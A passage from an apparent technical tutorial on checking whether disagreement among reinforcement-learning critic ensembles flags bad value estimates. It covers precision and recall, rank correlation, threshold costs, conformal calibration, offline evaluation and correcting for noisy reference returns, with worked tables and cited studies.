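Rescaling can hide errors too. *RE-SAC* (2026), the paper on the bus-control method discussed earlier, compares critics with returns from 50 episodes. It rescales each algorithm's predictions to match the mean and standard deviation of the returns, then uses whichever critic is closest at each state. The paper warns that the result is not a calibrated error. On the four-state chain, rescaling would make the doubled values exactly correct.

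### Scoring the flag

Suppose a test of 1,000 states finds 100 bad estimates. The flag marks 60 of these and raises 90 false alarms.

| | Bad estimate | Acceptable estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged estimates that are bad, here 60/150, or 40%. Recall is the share of bad estimates that the flag marks, here 60/100, or 60%. The flag misses the other 40 bad estimates, so the error rate among the 850 accepted estimates is 4.7%, compared with 10% before flagging. Flagging 150 states at random would have left that rate at 10% on average, so the flag is informative.

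Precision depends on how common bad estimates are. If only 10 of the 1,000 estimates were bad, the same recall and the same 10% false alarm rate would give 6 correct flags and 99 false alarms, a precision of about 6%. A test that includes many unusual states can make precision look much better than it will be in use, so the two groups of states in step 1 need separate results.

Rank correlation measures whether larger disagreement tends to go with larger error, and it doesn't require a threshold. Spearman's version ranks the disagreements and the errors separately, then computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no tendency either way.

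| State | Disagreement | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Only B and C are out of order, and the rank correlation is 0.9. If the critics agreed on a value at A that was wrong by 0.40, the correlation would fall to 0.3. Dividing every disagreement by ten would not change the correlation, so a high rank correlation does not show that the disagreements are the right size.

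Singh found that disagreement ranked errors well but understated their size in an ensemble of five models that predict a four-legged robot's movements. At 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. One cause was that the software fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, which resembles using a shared TD target. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. The test covered one robot and one dataset.

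Another common score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate has higher disagreement than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A value of 0.5 means the disagreement is uninformative. *Wrong Together* (2026), which studies models that simulate users' answers, reports an AUROC of 0.71 for absolute estimates and 0.87 for differences between them. The simulators shared 58% of their error variance, and much of that was constant across countries, so it would cancel when countries are compared. Critics may show the same pattern, since an error common to every action in a state cancels when the agent compares actions. The flag is therefore worth scoring on both values and differences.

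### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold flags more bad estimates but also more good ones. In the table below, each unflagged bad estimate lowers the agent's return by 0.5, and each flag lowers it by 0.05 because a safer but slightly worse policy takes over. The middle row is the example above, and the other rows are invented to go with it.

| Threshold | Bad estimates flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Error rate among accepted | Total cost |
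|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30 | 15 | 67% | 30% | 7.3% | 37.25 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 60% | 4.7% | 27.5 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 300 | 21% | 80% | 3.2% | 29 |

With these losses, flagging a state is worthwhile if its estimate has more than a 10% chance of being bad, so a flag with 40% precision is worthwhile. Never flagging and always flagging would each give a total loss of 50. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 flags another 230 states, but only 20 of them (9%) are bad, so the change is not quite worthwhile.

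The designer should choose the threshold on one set of states and report the results on another, because the best threshold for any sample partly fits that sample's noise. Singh rescaled the robot ensemble's disagreement on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to its correct value, but not the share within two, and the rescaled disagreement still understated the largest errors.

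Split conformal prediction can bound new errors without assuming they are normally distributed. Suppose the designer measures the error at 99 randomly chosen states and divides each error by the disagreement at that state. If the 90th smallest ratio is 3, a new state drawn in the same way has at least a 90% chance of a ratio of 3 or less. A cautious threshold for flagging errors above 0.1 is then a disagreement of 0.033, because three times that is about 0.1. However, the 90% is an average over states, and the exceptions may be concentrated where critics agree on a wrong value.

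*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses a less demanding version for offline learning. It divides the disagreement by a high quantile of the absolute TD errors on held-out transitions, which makes thresholds comparable between tasks with different reward scales. In a single-seed test on one dataset, removing the division lowered the agent's score from 59.3 to 16.1. But TD errors can be zero even when the values are wrong, so the method does not replace a comparison with returns.

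### When the policy changes

A calibrated threshold applies to the policy and critics that the designer tested. Updating the policy changes the true values and the states the policy visits. If the actor also avoids disagreement, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that the critics share. Upadhyay notes that the conformal guarantee holds at calibration time but not throughout training. UNIQ recomputes its scale periodically.

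Repeating the full test after every update would take a lot of work, but a small sample of unflagged states can show whether the flag has deteriorated. In the example, 100 unflagged states should contain about five bad estimates. If the error rate hadn't changed, 12 or more would turn up less than 1% of the time, so finding 12 would justify a new calibration.

Using the same starting states at each check makes the results easier to compare. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this to measure how policies change during training, and keeps those states separate from the ones it uses for validation. When testing a disagreement flag, the designer should also add states that only the new policy visits, because a fixed sample would miss them.

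### What the published tests found

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) proposed four requirements for uncertainty estimates and tested four methods, each combined with DQN, on three small control tasks with five seeds. Two of the methods were dropout and ensembles. The other two were deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features, and PostNet, which estimates how common those features were in training.

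| Requirement | Methods that met it |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls as the agent trains longer in an environment | PostNet |
| Exploring by epistemic uncertainty takes fewer samples than exploring by aleatoric uncertainty | Dropout, ensemble, PostNet |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | Deep kernel learning, PostNet |
| Acting on samples from epistemic uncertainty generalises better than acting on samples from aleatoric uncertainty | Dropout, ensemble, PostNet |

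The ensemble's uncertainty did not fall with training, and it was poor at distinguishing states made of pure random noise from real ones, which should be easy. Both results are reasons for caution about using an ensemble as a flag. But none of the four requirements involves comparing uncertainty with value error, so a method could meet them all and still miss most of the bad estimates in familiar states.

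In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) compared disagreement directly with error. They trained one reward model on a large set of human preferences between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from that model, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

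The reward models were nevertheless well calibrated on average. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. This did not guarantee that disagreement could identify the wrong predictions. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label also worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. The later finding that separate pretraining runs make better ensembles is consistent with this explanation. Their study covered only summarisation, and reward models do not bootstrap, so disagreement between critics could work better or worse.

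In a newer study of value functions, Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared ordinary TD learning with a method that learns the reward-based value separately from the effect of each critic's random prior. On a cartpole task, ordinary TD learning produced similar uncertainty estimates for common and rare states. The new method produced low estimates for common states and high estimates for rare ones. Its estimates also matched the measured value errors more closely. On the simulated running task, the improvement depended on how quickly the prior varied between states. Both methods still predicted the values of some rare states poorly.

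Their supervised learning tests show that recognising unfamiliar inputs and ranking errors are different abilities. The table gives averages over eight standard datasets. AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones with large errors, and the correlation is between uncertainty and error size over all test inputs.

| Method | AUROC | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
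| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ensemble with random network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Ensemble with fast-varying random wave priors | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Ensemble with slower-varying random wave priors | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The plain ensemble was the worst at recognising unfamiliar inputs but the best at ranking errors. The two abilities also differed in BCPPO, where the critics' disagreement responded to missing data but did not track prediction error. A designer who wants to find inaccurate value estimates should therefore not choose a method by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

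### When new episodes are impossible

In offline reinforcement learning, a designer can set aside complete recorded episodes before training and compare the critics' estimates with the returns in those episodes. The returns come from the policy that collected the data, so this directly tests only critics that estimate that policy's value. Each state also usually has only one return, which is too noisy to show whether an individual estimate is wrong.

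Averages over groups of states are more reliable than single returns. With 400 flagged states from separate episodes and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average return has a standard error of 0.025. An average overestimate of 0.1 would be four standard errors from zero. But if half the estimates are 0.1 too high and half are 0.1 too low, the errors cancel in the average.

*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects this kind of average error by adjusting a critic's predictions using offline data, without assuming that the critic's functional form can represent the true values. Such a correction can make a prediction of 0.8 match the average value of the states that receive it. It cannot separate a state worth 0.6 from one worth 1.0 if both receive that prediction, and it still depends on how well the data cover the policy.

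If the policy differs from the one that collected the data, the designer needs off-policy evaluation, such as the doubly robust estimate described earlier. This usually gives an average over many starting states, so it can show whether flagged groups have larger errors but not which individual estimates are wrong. It also fails where the data lack the policy's actions, which is where a flag matters most. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its off-policy estimates against values from simulated episodes. A designer could run the same kind of test in a similar simulator before relying on off-policy estimates where new episodes can't be run.

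### Correcting for a noisy reference

Independent measurements can also serve as a reference, for example a second sensor, a human rating or a program that checks whether the agent completed its task. Any noise in the reference looks like an error that all the critics share. If the reference is V + η, where η is its noise, the measured error of critic i is

V_i − (V + η) = e_i − η

The same −η appears in every critic's measured error. Afrin and Shihab prove that if η has variance τ² and is independent of the critics' errors, it adds τ² to the covariance between any two critics' measured errors. η does not change the disagreement between critics.

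A second reference with independent noise corrects this. We measure one critic's error against the first reference and the other's against the second:

Cov(e_i − η₁, e_j − η₂) = Cov(e_i, e_j)

The noise disappears because η₁ and η₂ are unrelated to each other and to the critics' errors. The same method gives the squared error of the ensemble's mean. Suppose the mean is 0.2 too high, and each reference is independently 0.3 too high or too low with equal probability. Measured against one reference, the mean's error is −0.1 or 0.5, and its square averages 0.13. The product of the errors measured against the two references averages 0.04, which is the correct squared error.

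When new episodes are possible, the designer can split the episodes from each state into two halves and use the mean return of each half as a reference. Subtracting each reference from the value estimate and multiplying the two differences gives an estimate of the squared error. On average, random returns don't inflate this estimate, so the designer doesn't need to estimate their standard error. The product for a single state can be negative, so the method is suited to averages over many states.

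The correction fails if the references share an error. If the two references' noise in the last example had a correlation of 0.5, the product would average 0.085, more than twice the correct figure. Afrin and Shihab confirmed the correction only in simulations with independent noise. The scores of two language models they compared as references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. References that differ this much cannot both be accurate, and we cannot use the correction to determine which to trust. An exact check of the result and a human rating would be a better pair than two similar models.

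### Diagnosing the result

A flag can be working correctly even when disagreement is high and error is low. If two critics are wrong by 0.3 in opposite directions, their mean is exactly right, although either critic alone would mislead the agent. When disagreement is low and error is high, the critics usually share an error. Before changing them, the designer should rule out a fault in the test, such as truncated episodes or a discount that differs from the one the critics use.

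Low disagreement and low measured error can also mislead if the test used the same faulty equipment as training. For instance, the faulty sensor in the earlier chain example would halve both the measured returns and the critics' values. Checking a few rewards by another method would reveal the fault.

| Disagreement | Measured error | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Missing data, or critics that extrapolate differently | Collect data there, or use a safer policy if that is impossible. Retrain and test again. |
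| High | Low | Errors that cancel in the mean, critics for different policies, or a threshold that is too low | Check that all critics use the same policy and reward convention. Test each critic separately, then recalibrate the threshold. |
| Low | High | A shared target, encoder, dataset or recording fault, or a fault in the test | Check the returns first. Then add an estimate that does not share the suspected cause. |
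| Low | Low | Accurate estimates, or a fault that affects both training and testing | Check some rewards independently. Keep testing unflagged states, especially after the policy changes. |
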